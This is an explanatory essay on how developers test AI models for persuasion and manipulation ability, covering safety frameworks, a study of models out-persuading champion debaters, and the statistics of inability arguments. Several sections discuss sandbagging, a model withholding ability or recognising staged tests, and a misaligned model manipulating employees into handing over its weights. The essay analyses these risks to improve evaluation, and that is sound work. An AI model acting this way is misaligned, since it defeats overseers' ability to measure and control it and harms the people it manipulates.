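The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the tracked categories to three and left out persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The same update made sandbagging a research category, which means that OpenAI develops tests for it but it does not yet meet the criteria for tracking.

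In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue, or deal with it through its existing rules on development and use. The forum commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category, and called its inclusion one of the first version's best features.

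The measures that replaced tracking restrict what customers may do with the model and what it should agree to do, so OpenAI does not need a low persuasion score to justify them. But a large increase in persuasiveness would no longer trigger anything under the 2025 framework, even though it would make every failure of those restrictions more harmful.

### Released models against expert persuaders

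Independent testers have measured how persuasive some well-known models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford led the work, which first appeared in June.

In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

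The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI models moved people by about 13 points more than the control, 4.6 points more than the debaters. Professional fundraisers moved people by 6.9 points.

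In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the donated share by 21.3 percentage points over the control group, and fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 6.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues list the models by their public names, and their main text mentions neither refusals nor helpful-only versions. Refusals probably mattered little, because the topics were ordinary policies and a charity, and the prompts told the models to persuade with information. The results therefore rule out the broad claim that these models cannot persuade people. If one of them scored low on a manipulation test, the explanation would have to involve something specific to that test, such as safety training, the techniques required or a much harder task.

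The table sets these tests beside Google's.

| Test | Version tested | Measure | Result | Refusals or helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, use of manipulation | Several versions of Gemini 3 Pro | How often the model used manipulative cues | More often than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated |
| Google, effect on people | Several versions of Gemini 3 Pro, including the final one | Change in beliefs and behaviour, compared with flashcards | Better than flashcards on most measures, no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated |
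| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4, ChatGPT-4o and two releases of Claude Opus (4.1 and 4.6) | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | About 13 points | Not stated in the main text |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Claude Opus 4.6 | Share of a £1 bonus donated, compared with a neutral chat | 21.3 percentage points | Not stated in the main text |

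Test settings can also change the result substantially. Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI persuaders to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, about 50 words every 90 seconds, whereas the models normally wrote almost 300 words almost instantly. The limit lowered the persuasive effect by 4.2 points, nearly a third, and the AI only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. A tester who capped replies for convenience could underestimate the effect by a similar amount without noticing. A sandbagging model might achieve part of the same reduction by writing short replies, which would hardly look suspicious.

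The limited models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods, since whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This fits the earlier estimate that honesty training would reduce a model's persuasiveness on political topics relatively little, although these are only correlations because the experiment did not vary accuracy directly.

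The timing of the measurement matters even more. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. A developer who measured only the lasting effect could report a low score for a model that had been very persuasive at first. That score might be right for an argument about public opinion, but not for one about scams, where the victim has to stay persuaded only until the payment goes through.

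### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, is clearer than Google's framework about which version counts. The code is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

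In the code's risk assessments, "model" generally includes the most advanced versions of a model and versions of these with limited or no safety mitigations. A developer who tests only a version that refuses would therefore leave out part of what the code covers.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must also elicit the model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Strategic withholding would be a form of this deception. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do, such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. If scammers could fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, a tester who used only prompts would not match them.

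The code's examples of how to show that a result is sound include measuring statistical power and repeating a test with safety mitigations of different strengths. Comparing a deployed model with its helpful-only version does the latter. The code does not prescribe a particular experiment for separating reluctance from inability.

Another part of the code could accidentally reward reluctance. A developer may classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on a set of light benchmarks. If two models are equally able to persuade but the new one refuses more often, the new one would score lower. Another condition requires the developer to consider known differences between the models, including their safety mitigations, but extra safety training would hardly look like a reason for concern. The comparison works as intended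 only if the benchmarks draw out both models' abilities.

### How many failures an inability argument needs

Dassanayake and colleagues consider the risk of a misaligned model manipulating employees inside an AI company, for instance into giving it access to its own weights. As an example of a suitable limit on the model's success rate, they suggest 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% on each task.

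If the true success rate were exactly 0.1%, each independent trial would fail with probability 0.999. A developer who sees only failures needs enough of them that such a run would happen at most 1% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

Each task therefore needs about 4,603 trials with no successes. A single success would raise the number to roughly 6,600. With 421 trials, the size of Google's chatbot condition, even no successes would show only that the success rate is below about 1.1%.

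The calculation assumes that the model tried every time. If it tried in only a fifth of the trials, the data contain about 921 attempts, and the upper limit on its success rate when trying is:

1 − 0.01^(1/921) ≈ 0.5%

This is five times the limit the developer wanted. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as attempts become rarer.

| Share of trials in which the model tries | Attempts in 4,603 trials | Upper limit on success when it tries |
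|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,603 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 921 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 230 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 46 | 9.5% |
| 0% | 0 | None |

A developer would need about 23,000 trials to get back to 0.1% with a model that tries a fifth of the time. The attempts also have to be representative. If the model agrees to coax people into clicking a link but refuses to ask for their passwords, its failures with links, however many, are not evidence that it would fail to get passwords.

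A threshold of 0.1% suits tasks where success is clear and would almost never happen on its own. One example is Hidden Agenda, a 2024 Google DeepMind test in which the model had to trick people into actions such as clicking a suspicious link or running code. The threshold does not suit tests of belief, because many people change their minds after reading a few cards. For those tests, a developer needs an upper limit on the persuasive effect.

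Suppose a model moves people by 4 points, in a test with 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error is about 0.95, so the upper limit at 99% confidence is:

4 + 2.33 × 0.95 ≈ 6.2 points

Suppose the upper limit on the model's average effect is 6.2 points, but the model tried to persuade in only 40% of conversations and moved nobody in the rest. The limit on its effect when trying is then 6.2 / 0.4, or about 15.5 points. A developer who considers 10 points dangerous could not use this test to rule out a dangerous level of ability, even though the limit on the average effect is below 10.

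More trials cannot rule out strategic withholding. A model could write 4,603 deliberately weak messages, and each would count as an attempt. The 99% confidence accounts only for the chance of an unlucky sample, not for the possibility that the model was holding back. If the developer still thinks after every other check that there is a 5% chance the model is capable and withheld its ability, it cannot be more than 95% confident that the model is incapable, however many people it tests.

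Dassanayake and colleagues recognise both problems. Besides methods covered earlier, such as testing a helpful-only version, varying the context and adding noise, they suggest forcing random variation into the model's outputs. This should make it harder for a model to underperform consistently without either showing its true ability or becoming less effective at its real work. They caution that none of these methods can yet provide complete assurance.

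Dassanayake and colleagues consider a safety argument weaker if it shows only that the model lacks a prerequisite skill, such as strategic planning, because the list of necessary skills may be incomplete and strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. They recommend strict thresholds that leave room for later improvements from new tools or fine-tuning.

In 2025, they thought AI companies could still rely on inability arguments, because the models of the time were unlikely to be capable of advanced manipulation attacks. Now that released models have out-persuaded champion debaters, that assumption needs new evidence. Changing someone's view of a policy is still very different from persuading an engineer to hand over a model's weights. But a developer would have to show the difference by testing the harder task, since ordinary persuasion scores no longer give much reassurance.

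### Why reluctance does not count as inability

An inability argument concerns what would happen if the model tried, and a reluctant model has not tried. A developer that treats its low score as evidence of inability can easily count the same refusals twice.

Suppose a model gets 12% of people to reveal a password when it tries, but tries in only 5% of conversations, so its overall success rate is 0.6%. The developer reports 0.6% as the model's ability, then estimates the remaining risk at 0.03% because the model refuses 95% of such requests. This counts the refusals twice, since they had already lowered the figure from 12% to 0.6%. Ordinary users who make the same requests would succeed 0.6% of the time, and someone who removed the refusals without damaging the model would succeed 12% of the time.

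The refusals are still valuable evidence of how the model will respond to similar requests. A developer can use them to argue that its safeguards work if it tests those safeguards with the phrasings, settings and jailbreaks that misusers would try. It also has to repeat the tests for each release, since Kowal and colleagues found large changes in attempt rates between versions.

The safety argument also depends on who has the weights. Google recommends stronger security for models that reach its manipulation level, because anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. If a developer publishes the weights, the argument should rely very little on the model's refusals.

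Refusals are even weaker evidence of how a misaligned model would behave. A model that has learned to refuse scammers' requests for help might still manipulate an employee to achieve its own goal. Dassanayake and colleagues think current ways of showing that a model is trustworthy are largely insufficient. One method, giving the model a staged opportunity to misbehave, is unreliable if the model recognises the test.
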